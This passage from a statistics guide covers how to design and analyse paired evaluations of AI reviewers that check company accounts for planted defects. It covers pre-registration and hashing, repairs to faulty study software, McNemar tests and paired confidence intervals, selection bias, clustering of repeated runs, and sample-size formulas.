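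When the plan is ready, the researchers calculate its hash, a short string of characters that software derives from a file. Changing even a comma in the file produces a different hash, so anyone who has the original hash can check that the plan is still the same. The hash should also cover the defect list, the prompts and the analysis program, because otherwise the researchers could change those files without changing the hash. To show when they wrote the plan, the researchers need a date recorded by someone else, since the hash doesn't include one and they can alter the dates in their own records. Xu and Chen registered their fourth study on the Open Science Framework, a public service for research plans, at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026, and froze the plan in their own repository four minutes later.

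Even an outside timestamp doesn't show what the researchers had already seen. Dong discloses that one analysis was registered a day after its main result had been computed, in a document that claimed the opposite order. Dong has withdrawn the document and now describes the analysis as unregistered. There were smaller lapses too. One amendment went into the record together with the rebuilt test items it was meant to govern, and another came after two pilot readings to which it already applied. (An AI agent designed, ran and analysed the studies under Dong's direction.)

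In the accounts study, the random codes on the files can guard against this. If someone outside the team holds the key and releases it only after the registration is public and all the verdicts have been recorded, nobody on the team can calculate *J* before then.

### When something breaks midway

Part of the plan is software, and software has bugs. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, classify repairs to registered studies by the type of fault and by whether data collection had begun. They base this on three repairs in their own research programme, in which a language model proposed rules for problems such as factory scheduling. The fourth column applies the same classes to the accounts study:

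| Type of fault | How it shows | What happened to Chen and colleagues | Possible case in the accounts study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | The run crashes | The program stopped after 37 pairs because it couldn't replace an unsolvable test case | The reviewer's software fails on very long documents |
| Feasibility | Results are all at one extreme | Every valid payment scheme cost at least 60, but the budget was 50 | The reviewer has no access to the documents that contradict the defects |
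| Correctness | Nothing looks wrong | Scoring one proposal altered the data for the next | The scorer reads the wrong twin's verdict |

Chen and colleagues caught the second and third faults in trial runs and discarded the trial data. If they had missed the budget fault, every proposal would have failed, and they might have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes. The crash was harder to handle because they had already collected 37 pairs. Their registered text required the program to replace unsolvable cases, so the repair made the program follow the plan. They also checked that none of the 37 pairs contained an unsolvable test case, and published the check so that others could rerun it. They ask for such a check with every repair made after data collection begins, because readers can't verify a bare statement that the earlier data are unaffected.

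Correctness faults are the most dangerous because the study still runs to the end and produces plausible numbers. In one of Dong's studies, reviewers completed 384 readings of the wrong program. The automatic checks correctly confirmed that the program was identical in every condition. The agent running the study found the mistake only when it read a sheet of individual cases and noticed that a program returned exactly what its tests were supposed to reject.

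Once data exist, Chen and colleagues prohibit any change to the criteria, the thresholds or the scoring. They argue that no later check can vouch for measurements that the software computed wrongly from the start. This is too strict for some cases, because if the researchers have saved every review, they can score the reviews again with a corrected program. But by then they may have seen the results, and there may be more than one way to correct the program. The safest course is to report the registered analysis and the corrected one side by side, label the second as a deviation, and run new pairs if the conclusion depends on it. (The classification rests on three cases that Chen and colleagues judged themselves, and it doesn't say how to choose new values, such as the budget of 100 that replaced 50.)

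Researchers can also register the consequences of a deviation. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen had promised to record the hashes of all the prompts before the main calls began. The software saved each prompt and its hash just before sending it, but nobody put the full lists on record beforehand. An outside review by an AI system pointed this out after the results were known. Under their own rules, any recorded deviation made every result of the study descriptive. They reran the analysis, got the same 8,426 numbers, and withdrew the labels that had marked five of 12 claims as meeting their criteria. That penalty was severe for a lapse that changed no data. It would be better to base the penalty on what the deviation could have affected, and to set it before anyone knows which results are at stake.

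### Does registration make a study good?

The main objection is that registering a poor hypothesis or a weak test doesn't improve it, as Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020. If all the defects in the accounts study were as blatant as negative sales, almost any reviewer would find them, and predicting this in advance wouldn't make the result more interesting. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, makes the related complaint that published psychology studies support nearly all their hypotheses, although science advances by finding out where it is wrong. He points to decades of calls for better theories and for "strong inference", designing experiments so that rival explanations predict different results.

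The objection is right about the limits of registration. Xu and Chen registered their claims, but seven of the nine that held are still not very informative. One reply is that registration has the narrower purpose of letting readers distinguish a prediction from an explanation that came later. It also leaves researchers free to explore. Dong's reversal under the looser flagging rule came from an unregistered analysis, and it is useful because the analysis is labeled as unregistered, so readers know how much weight to give it.

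Another reply is that writing the plan can improve the test. Researchers who have to describe a reversed result and choose a margin may notice that their design can't produce one of the verdicts while there is still time to change the design. Registered psychology studies have larger samples, which fits this argument, but careful researchers may simply be more likely to register. Writing a plan also doesn't always expose such problems, as Zhu and Zhang's unreachable stability thresholds show.

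A better hypothesis for the accounts study would distinguish between two explanations of how the reviewer finds defects. If it checks figures against the documents, it should do much worse when it can't open them. If it mostly reacts to figures that look odd, removing the documents should make little difference. Testing a registered prediction about the change in *J* could then provide evidence against either explanation, whereas the prediction that *J* is above zero is consistent with both.

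## Confidence intervals for paired differences

The registered verdict on the accounts study depends on the 95% confidence interval for *J*. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. To calculate the interval, the researchers need to know which members of each pair were flagged.

### The pair table

Suppose the 100 pairs break down like this:

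| | Clean twin flagged | Clean twin not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective version flagged | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Defective version not flagged | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The reviewer gave both versions the same verdict in 50 pairs. The other 50 are discordant, and they alone determine the difference, because the 15 pairs with two flags count equally towards both rates. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the reviewer flagged only the defective version, *c* the number in which it flagged only the clean twin, and *n* the number of pairs. Then

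*J* = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (45 − 5) / 100 = 0.40.

The standard error measures how much this figure would typically vary from one sample of base cases to another. To derive it, give each pair a score of +1 if the reviewer flagged only the defective version, −1 if it flagged only the clean twin, and 0 otherwise. *J* is the average score. The average squared score is (45 + 5)/100 = 0.50, because +1 and −1 both have a square of 1. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the square of the average, or 0.50 − 0.40² = 0.34. Dividing by the number of pairs and taking the square root gives √(0.34/100) = 0.058. In a single formula,

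standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(50 − 16) / 100 = 0.058.

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.29 to 0.51. It lies wholly above zero, so the registered verdict is "supported". (The formula assumes that the pairs are independent of each other, which may not hold if several share a source document.)

The minus sign under the root is easy to get wrong. Tango (1998), in *Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions*, found a plus sign in its place in a worked example from Douglas Altman's well-known medical statistics textbook. The example compared the sleeping difficulties of 32 marijuana users with those of 32 matched controls, and the mistake widened the interval from (−0.01, 0.39) to (−0.03, 0.41). In the accounts study, the same mistake would raise the standard error from 0.058 to 0.081.

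### How much pairing helps

If the defective and clean versions came from unrelated base cases, the standard error would depend only on the two rates:

√(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100) = 0.063.

Pairing therefore improves precision only slightly in the accounts study. To match it, the researchers would need about 118 unrelated cases in each group instead of 100. The benefit depends on how closely the two verdicts in a pair go together. These four studies all have a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%:

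| Pattern | Both flagged | Only defective | Only clean | Neither | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag on a clean twin comes with one on its defective version | 20 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0.049 |
| The accounts study | 15 | 45 | 5 | 35 | 0.058 |
| The two verdicts are unrelated | 12 | 48 | 8 | 32 | 0.063 |
| The reviewer never flags both | 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.080 |

Pairing helps most when the reviewer's verdict depends mainly on the base case. Suppose a reviewer flags 40 of the 100 questions in both versions and another 10 only in the version with the planted defect. *J* is then 0.10, with a paired standard error of 0.03 and an unpaired one of 0.07. The paired interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16, while the unpaired one runs from −0.04 to 0.24 and includes zero. An unpaired study would need more than 500 cases in each group to get the same precision.

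Pairing doesn't improve precision when the two verdicts are unrelated, and it makes precision worse when they are negatively correlated. A reviewer might produce the negative correlation in the last row of the table if it saw both versions in one prompt and assumed that exactly one was defective. Twins also protect against differences in difficulty, even when they don't reduce the standard error.

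### The McNemar test

The McNemar test is the usual significance test for paired yes-or-no verdicts. If planting a defect made no difference to the flag rate, a discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way. The exact version of the test gives the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For 50 discordant pairs split 45 to 5, this probability is about four in a billion.

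A medical study of 21 children gives a smaller example. After a stem cell transplant, eight children changed status on a measure of airway sensitivity, seven for the worse and one for the better. If both directions were equally likely, the changes would be like eight coin tosses, which have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences. One sequence has no heads and eight have exactly one, so the chance of at most one head is 9/256. Doubling this to allow for an uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of 18/256 = 0.070.

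*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) uses this example to show that the exact test is too cautious. An approximate version divides the difference between the two discordant counts by the square root of their total, (7 − 1)/√8 = 2.12, which gives a p-value of 0.034. The exact test is cautious because eight discordant pairs allow only a few possible p-values. The next one below 0.070 is 2/256, or 0.008, for a split of 8 to 0. A researcher who uses the usual 5% threshold would therefore get a false positive less than 1% of the time, but would miss many real effects.

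A compromise called the mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed split in each direction. In the example, this lowers the p-value from 0.070 to 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with between 10 and 100 pairs:

| Version | Average false-positive rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |
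| Approximate | 4.3% | 5.4% |

Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever using the exact version. A researcher may still prefer it because it guarantees that the rate can't exceed 5%, whereas the mid-p version has only been shown to stay below 5% in the scenarios they tried. Either choice is defensible if the researcher specifies it in the registration.

A p-value alone isn't enough, because the test ignores the pairs that agree. A split of 45 to 5 among the pairs that disagree gives the same p-value in a study of 100 pairs as in a study of 10,000, but *J* is 0.40 in the first and 0.004 in the second.

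Equal differences can also have different p-values. In one group of 30 cases from Xue's audit, each of the two language models reported the original defect eight fewer times when a second defect was present, a drop of 27 percentage points. After correction for six comparisons, the p-value was 0.031 for one model and 0.116 for the other. These values are consistent with discordant splits of 8 to 0 and 10 to 2. A reader who saw only "significant" and "not significant" might conclude that the second defect affected one model and not the other. For those splits, the simple formula gives intervals of about 0.11 to 0.42 and 0.06 to 0.47, which show how little the results differ.

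### When the simple interval fails

The simple interval's standard error is calculated from the observed counts, so the interval is unreliable when those counts are extreme. If the reviewer gave the same verdict on both versions in all 20 pairs of one defect type, *b* and *c* would both be zero and the interval would run from 0 to 0, even though 20 pairs can't establish with certainty that there is no difference. When the estimate of *J* is close to 1, the interval can extend past 1, the largest value *J* can take.

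*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions* (Newcombe, 1998) compared ten methods in 9,100 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The simple 95% interval contained the true difference only 85% of the time on average, and almost never in the worst scenario, where discordant pairs were very rare. Many of the scenarios had few discordant pairs, so the average exaggerates the problem for a study like this one, where half the pairs are discordant.

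A method called "exact" can still produce poor intervals. One of the ten methods calculates an exact interval for the split of the discordant pairs, then converts it into an interval for the difference by treating the number of discordant pairs as fixed. Its intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time on average, because the method ignores the uncertainty about how common discordant pairs are.

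Newcombe's preferred shortcut needs no special software. Suppose the reviewer did very well on the 20 pairs with a wrong unit:

| | Clean twin flagged | Clean twin not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective version flagged | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Defective version not flagged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 18 | 20 |

*J* is 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90, and the simple interval runs from 0.77 to 1.03. Newcombe's method takes four steps.

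1. Calculate a Wilson interval for each rate separately. For *x* flags on *n* versions, with *z* = 1.96, its two ends are (*x* + *z*²/2 ± *z*√(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²). This gives 0.839 to 1 for the detection rate and 0.028 to 0.301 for the false-alarm rate.

2. Measure how far each interval extends from its observed rate. The detection rate could be 0.161 lower but no higher. The false-alarm rate could be 0.072 lower or 0.201 higher.

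3. Calculate the correlation φ between the two verdicts. Multiply the two counts of agreeing pairs, subtract the product of the two discordant counts, and divide by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. If the numerator is positive, first reduce it by *n*/2, but not below zero. Here one of the totals is zero, so φ counts as zero.

4. Combine the distances. *J* would be lower if the detection rate were lower and the false-alarm rate higher, so the lower end is 0.90 − √(0.161² − 2φ × 0.161 × 0.201 + 0.201²) = 0.64. The upper end uses the opposite distances and is 0.90 + √(0² − 2φ × 0 × 0.072 + 0.072²) = 0.97.

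The resulting interval, 0.64 to 0.97, stays within the possible range and extends much lower than the simple interval. In Newcombe's scenarios, this method's intervals contained the true difference 97% of the time on average and never less than 90%. For all 100 pairs in the accounts study, φ is 0.13 and the interval runs from 0.28 to 0.51, almost the same as the simple one.

Tango's interval contains every candidate value for the true difference that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed difference, with the standard error calculated as if that candidate were correct. For the wrong-unit pairs, it runs from 0.59 to 0.97. When the candidate value is zero, the calculation is identical to the approximate McNemar test, so the interval excludes zero exactly when that test is significant at the 5% level.

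With no discordant pairs, Tango's interval is ±*z*²/(*n* + *z*²), which gives ±0.16 for 20 pairs and ±0.04 for 100. In one of Tango's simulations, with 30 pairs and discordance possible in only one direction, the simple interval contained the true value 80% of the time and his own 98%. His interval was more cautious than necessary, but that is safer than missing the true value too often. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* reports that Tango's interval was also among the best in separate simulations by Wenzel and Zapf.

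The accounts study could use either score interval throughout. The choice hardly affects the main result but matters for the five defect types, which have only 20 pairs each. The researchers should name the method in the registration, because an interval that barely excludes zero under one method may include it under another.

### Comparing two reviewers

Suppose the researchers want to know whether a new reviewer is better than the old one. They give the new one the same 100 pairs, and it flags 70 defective versions and 16 clean twins, so its *J* is 0.54, compared with 0.40 for the old reviewer.

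Each pair already has a score of +1, 0 or −1 for the old reviewer, and it gets another for the new one:

| | New reviewer +1 | New reviewer 0 | New reviewer −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old reviewer +1 | 36 | 9 | 0 | 45 |
| Old reviewer 0 | 22 | 27 | 1 | 50 |
| Old reviewer −1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 58 | 38 | 4 | 100 |

The researchers subtract the old score from the new one in each pair. The difference is +1 in 24 pairs (22 + 2), −1 in 10 pairs (9 + 1), and 0 in the remaining 66. The average difference is (24 − 10)/100 = 0.14, which equals 0.54 − 0.40. The earlier formula gives a standard error of √(34 − 14²/100)/100 = 0.057, so the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.25. The new reviewer is probably better, but the improvement may be very small. An exact McNemar test on the 24 to 10 split gives a p-value of 0.024.

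In some studies, the difference in a pair can be +2 or −2, when one reviewer flags only the defective version and the other flags only the clean twin. The average difference is still the difference in *J*, but such a pair adds 4 to the sum of squares, whereas a difference of ±1 adds 1. If *d* is the difference in each pair, the general formula for the standard error is √(Σ*d*² − (Σ*d*)²/*n*) / *n*. The McNemar test no longer applies directly, because it would count a difference of 2 the same as a difference of 1.

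The separate confidence intervals for *J* run from 0.29 to 0.51 for the old reviewer and from 0.43 to 0.65 for the new one. These intervals overlap, so researchers who compare the reviewers by checking for overlap, as many would, might wrongly conclude that the study found no difference.

Requiring the two confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference. The intervals stop overlapping only when the difference between the estimates exceeds the sum of their half-widths, 0.114 + 0.112 = 0.226. But even if the estimates are independent, one is unlikely to be far too high while the other is far too low, so the half-width of the interval for their difference is only √(0.114² + 0.112²) = 0.16.

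The two estimates here aren't independent either, because both reviewers judged the same pairs, and both find blatant defects easier to catch than subtle ones. Subtracting within pairs removes this shared variation and reduces the half-width to 0.11. If the new reviewer had judged 100 different pairs, the same difference of 0.14 would have had an interval from −0.02 to 0.30.

If two simple intervals don't overlap, the interval for the difference will always exclude zero. If they do overlap, it may or may not exclude zero, even when one reviewer's *J* differs significantly from zero and the other's doesn't. For example, two reviewers with intervals from 0.01 to 0.23 and from −0.01 to 0.21 are nearly identical, but only the first interval excludes zero.

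According to *Compbdt*, a paper on software for comparing diagnostic tests, medical researchers have traditionally tested for differences in detection rates and false-alarm rates separately. The accounts researchers should report both differences alongside the difference in *J*, which can hide a trade-off. If one reviewer flags ten more defective versions and ten more clean twins than another, the two have the same *J*, but the first gives people ten more false alarms to deal with. The difference in *J* should decide which reviewer discriminates better, and the two rates can then show whether the improvement came from catching more defects or raising fewer false alarms.

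### All injected defects or only those that reached the reviewer

So far, *J* has been an average over every injected defect. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 pairs, the pipeline repaired the defect before the reviewer saw the work:

| | Pairs | Both flagged | Only defective | Only clean | Neither | *J* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All injected | 100 | 15 | 45 | 5 | 35 | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
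| Reached the reviewer | 80 | 12 | 43 | 3 | 22 | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Repaired earlier | 20 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

The first row estimates how much planting a defect in this pipeline changes the chance of a flag, which is the right quantity for someone who wants to know how often the reviewer will raise an alarm when the extractor makes a mistake. The second row is closer to the reviewer's own skill because it excludes errors that were no longer there to catch. A low *J* over all injected defects isn't necessarily bad, since a pipeline that repaired every defect would have a *J* of zero.

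If the defective and clean versions run separately, dropping the 20 repaired pairs and reporting 0.50 can leave a set of pairs whose versions differ in ways other than the planted defect. This is because the researchers learn which defects reached the reviewer only from the defective runs, after planting the defects, so they select pairs using the results of one version.

An extreme example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a reviewer can't notice planted defects. Half of all runs are careless by chance, with or without a planted defect. The reviewer flags every careless run for an unrelated error and never flags a careful one. Only careful runs repair the planted defect. Over 100 pairs, the reviewer flags about 50 defective versions and 50 clean twins, so *J* is correctly zero.

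Now the researchers keep only the 50 pairs in which the defect reached the reviewer. All 50 defective runs were careless, so the reviewer flagged every one. The selection did not depend on the clean runs, so only about half of the clean twins were careless, and the reviewer flagged about 25 of the 50. *J* is therefore 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50, which makes a reviewer with no ability to find planted defects look fairly good.

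Dropping both versions of each pair doesn't prevent this, because the selection still depends on what happened in only one of them. The selection would be harmless if carelessness came from a fixed feature of the base case, such as a bad scan, because both versions would share it. Researchers usually can't tell how much of the carelessness is fixed and how much is chance.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* shows how large the gap between the two averages can be. The validator's increase was 22.0 percentage points over all pairs, but 44.7 points over the 376 pairs in which the injected run made at least one tool call and all its calls were valid. This selection also lowered the share of wrong clean runs from 52.4% to 26.3% and changed the mix of models, leaving only one of GPT-4o-mini's 175 pairs. The 44.7 points therefore reflect a different mix of models and tasks as well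 as the effect of an error that got through.

We can keep every pair and still estimate *J* for the defects that reached the reviewer. If a repaired defect has no effect on the reviewer's verdict, the overall difference comes entirely from the defects that got through. Dividing the overall *J* by the share of defects that got through then gives their average effect. In the accounts study this is 0.40/0.80 = 0.50, which agrees with the second row of the table. For the reviewer that can't notice planted defects, it is 0/0.50 = 0, which is correct.

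The assumption can fail if the repair leaves a trace that the reviewer reacts to, such as a note that the extractor corrected a figure. The repaired pairs offer a partial check, but 20 pairs with an interval from −0.20 to 0.20 can't rule out a moderate effect. The estimate also becomes unstable when few defects get through, because its denominator is small.

A selected group may also be empty or too small to support any claim. In *SSCBench*, the model deepseek-v4-pro relied on the false report of a booking change in all 30 runs, but it never saw the evidence against the report beforehand. Its failure rate was therefore 100% over all runs but undefined for runs where it saw the evidence in time. When the fault was a swapped item option, agents relied on it in 15 of 25 runs where the evidence came in time and in 32 of 33 where it came late. The preprint treats such comparisons as descriptive,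 since the agents' own actions determined when the evidence appeared, and an agent that looks things up early may be more careful in general.

The accounts study registered the average over all 100 base cases as its estimand, so that should remain the main result. The researchers can also report the average for defects that reached the reviewer, and say whether they calculated it by dropping the other pairs or by dividing by the share of defects that reached the reviewer. They can include the number that did so for each defect type and component. If the main question is the reviewer's own skill, injecting the defects close to the reviewer avoids most of the difficulty.

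## Repeated runs, shared cases and sample size

The intervals above treat the 100 pairs as independent, with one verdict on each version. Many studies instead use a few cases and run each one several times, because rerunning a case takes less work than building a new base case. The extra runs add information, but usually much less than the same number of new cases would.

### What a repeated run is worth

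Suppose researchers run a reviewer three times on each of eight defective versions and get 24 verdicts. The reviewer will probably flag a blatant defect in all three runs and miss a very subtle one in all three, so the first verdict on a case often predicts the other two. The study still tests only eight defects, and a formula that treats the verdicts as 24 independent observations will give a confidence interval that is too narrow.

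The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variation in verdicts that comes from differences between cases. If ρ is 1, all the runs on a case agree, and the second and third runs add no information. If ρ is 0, runs on the same case are no more alike than runs on different cases, and all 24 runs count as independent observations.

Let σ² be the variance of a single verdict and *m* the number of runs per case. The sum of *m* independent verdicts would have a variance of *m*σ². Repeated verdicts on one case also vary together, which adds ρσ² for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of runs. Dividing the total by *m*σ² gives the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance:

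design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

With three runs per case and ρ = 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. The 24 runs therefore provide as much information as 24/2.4 = 10 independent runs.

A ρ of 0.7 is realistic but fairly high. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ for repeated runs of AI agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. Across models, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of agent tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. Even a tiny ρ matters when clusters are large. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* gives the example of a trial with 50 referrals from each medical practice and a ρ of 0.019. The design effect is 1.93, so the trial needs almost twice as many patients as one that randomises them individually.

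The same arithmetic applies when different cases share a source, as they would if the 100 questions in the accounts study came from only 20 companies. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many variants of each template. The standard deviation of a model's score on 100 problems was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, 95% intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

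The formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 2.77, but it grew by a factor of 3.52 on held-out questions. The draws from 100 templates used so much of the available supply that they varied less than the formula assumes. Sharing a source does less harm when the source is a weak predictor of difficulty. Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, whose software repair tasks come from 12 code repositories.

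### More runs or more cases

More runs reduce the noise in each case's result. They can't show how the reviewer would do on other cases, and with eight cases that uncertainty soon dominates. For ρ = 0.7:

| Design | Verdicts | Equivalent independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cases, 1 run each | 8 | 8 |
| 8 cases, 3 runs each | 24 | 10 |
| 8 cases, 10 runs each | 80 | 11 |
| 8 cases, unlimited runs | – | 11.4 |
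| 24 cases, 1 run each | 24 | 24 |

The limit is the number of cases divided by ρ. Repeated runs help more when verdicts on the same case vary a lot. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes ρ one third. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

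Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the study is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across similar questions. Adding runs can make an estimate for the 100 registered base cases as precise as researchers like, but they need more base cases to learn about company accounts in general.

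For *J*, researchers should calculate ρ from the differences between twins across repeated runs, because the difficulty that the twins share cancels out. Some defects are easier to spot than others, so planting a defect probably does not raise the chance of a flag by the same amount in every case. If it did, new runs would be about as useful as new cases.

Lowering the model's temperature makes repeated verdicts agree, but Miller advises against doing it to reduce noise. In one example with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature 0 always answers a question correctly if its probability of success was above one half, and otherwise always gets it wrong. This removes the noise within questions but triples the variance between them, which more runs can't reduce.

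### Eight code files, three runs each

*We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) shows how a real result is affected when the analyst stops counting repeated runs as separate cases. Kwon is the preprint's only author and also built the corpus. Kwon planted defects in eight code files and tested whether AI reviewers find more of them on a second pass. Two models from different families reviewed each file, one for logic and one for security.

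The study had four arms. In one, the models reviewed each file once. In two others they revised their findings in a second pass, either with or without seeing the other model's list. The fourth arm used an external review tool. Each arm reviewed each file three times, and these are the numbers of runs that named the planted defect:

| Arm | File 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
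| One pass | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| Two passes, list shown | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Two passes, list hidden | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 22 |
| External tool | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

In 21 of the 32 cells, the three runs agreed. The counts imply a ρ between about 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the arm, so 24 runs were worth perhaps 12 to 14 independent ones. Kwon first compared the totals with Fisher's exact test, which treats all 24 runs in an arm as independent, and then repeated the comparisons with the file as the unit:

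| Comparison | Runs that named the defect | *p*, runs as units | *p*, files as units |
|---|---|---|---|
| List hidden vs one pass | 22 vs 14 | 0.017 | 0.0625 |
| List shown vs external tool | 18 vs 9 | 0.019 | 0.109 |
| List hidden vs list shown | 22 vs 18 | 0.245 | 0.500 |
| List shown vs one pass | 18 vs 14 | 0.359 | 0.500 |

Both p-values that had been below 0.05 rose above it. The external tool was also at a disadvantage because 7 of its 24 runs produced no output.

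Differences between the first passes weaken the comparisons further. The three arms that used Kwon's own pipeline had identical stored prompts for the first pass, yet that pass found the defect in 14, 15 and 20 of 24 runs. The hidden-list arm led the one-pass arm by eight runs, but six of those were already there before the second pass began. Kwon hadn't recorded the exact model versions and settings, and the runs took place in several sessions, so something may have changed between arms. If verdicts vary by session, the session is another cluster, and more runs in the same session won't remove its effect.

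Comparing the first and second passes of the same run avoids this problem. The second pass gained three detections in one arm and two in the other, and lost none. All five gains came from the same file, so one of the eight files improved in each arm.

Kwon checked the scoring more thoroughly than the sample size. A keyword rule decided whether a run had named the defect. Kwon had tuned the rule to reproduce the totals of two arms, which might have favoured them, so Kwon rebuilt the keywords from the differences between the defective files and their clean copies. None of the 72 verdicts from the three pipeline arms changed. (One file, which accounts for nine of those verdicts, had no clean copy to rebuild from.)

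A language model separately judged whether each of the reviewers' claims about the code was true. It rejected all 206 invented claims that Kwon had mixed in, but these were easy to spot. For a harder test, Kwon slightly altered 12 true claims to make them false and mixed them with 12 unaltered ones. The model rejected all 12 false claims, accepted 11 of the true ones and gave no verdict on the other. Kwon had predicted that it would catch 40% to 75% of the false claims. But half of the false claims said that the code was correct, so the model might have rejected those without reading the file.

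Kwon sealed the final version of the scoring rule for the external tool's arm 4 minutes and 17 seconds after scoring began, when seven of the arm's eight files already had scores. The earlier versions are lost, so nobody can tell what changed, and Kwon doesn't claim that this rule was pre-registered.

### Analysing by case

The simplest remedy is to average within cases. For each file, researchers subtract one arm's share of successful runs from the other's, which leaves eight numbers to analyse instead of 48 verdicts. When the hidden-list arm is compared with the one-pass arm, the differences are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and they average 0.33. Dividing their standard deviation by √8 gives a standard error of 0.126. With so few cases, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.36 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.63.

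That interval excludes zero, although Kwon's *p*-value was 0.0625. The interval assumes that the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, and eight numbers, three of them zero, can't do much to support this. Kwon used a permutation test, which doesn't need the assumption. It has four steps:

1. Add up the differences between the two arms for each file. In successful runs they are 3, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2, which makes 8.
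2. Suppose that the arms are equally good, so that each file's difference was as likely to have the opposite sign.
3. Calculate the total for every combination of signs, always keeping the three runs on a file together. Only five differences aren't zero, so there are 2⁵ = 32 distinct combinations.
4. Count the combinations that give a total at least as far from zero as 8. Only all plus and all minus do, so *p* = 2/32 = 0.0625.

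The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, produces an interval instead. The software draws eight files at random from the eight, allowing repeats, and keeps all the runs of each file it draws. It calculates the average difference, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. None of the differences in Kwon's data is negative, so no resample can have a negative average, and the interval is bound to lie above zero. With so few files, the method underestimates how different a new set could be.

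Qiu measured how often such intervals contain the true score. On the maths problems, nominal 95% intervals contained it 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. On the software tasks, they contained it 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, because there was nothing to resample. When the evaluation itself has too few sources, researchers can estimate ρ from a pilot or earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests of single-attempt scores, the widened intervals contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time.

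The three methods should give similar answers in the accounts study, which has 100 base cases. If the questions come from 20 companies, researchers should average, permute or resample whole companies.

### The floor with few cases

When every case that differs favours the same side, the smallest possible two-sided *p*-value from this kind of permutation test depends only on how many such cases there are:

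| Cases, all in one direction | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided *p* | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

A study with five cases can't reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect and however many times the researchers run each case. A study with eight cases can, but only if the effect is very consistent. Kwon calculated the power, meaning the chance of detecting a real effect, on the generous assumption that no case favours the worse arm. Eight cases give about 80% power if each case has an 80% chance of favouring the better arm. If that chance is 60%, the same power takes 12 cases, and if it is 30%, it takes 25. More runs per case may help a little by revealing differences in cases that looked tied.

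### How many pairs a study needs

For paired yes-or-no verdicts, researchers can calculate the number of pairs before they start. Let δ be the smallest difference they want to detect and *p*<sub>d</sub> the share of pairs they expect to be discordant. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool, uses a formula that Connor published in 1987:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub>√*p*<sub>d</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>√(*p*<sub>d</sub> − δ²))² / δ².

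For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a difference of 0.10 with 30% discordant pairs, the study needs

*n* = (1.96 × √0.30 + 0.84 × √0.29)² / 0.01 ≈ 233 pairs.

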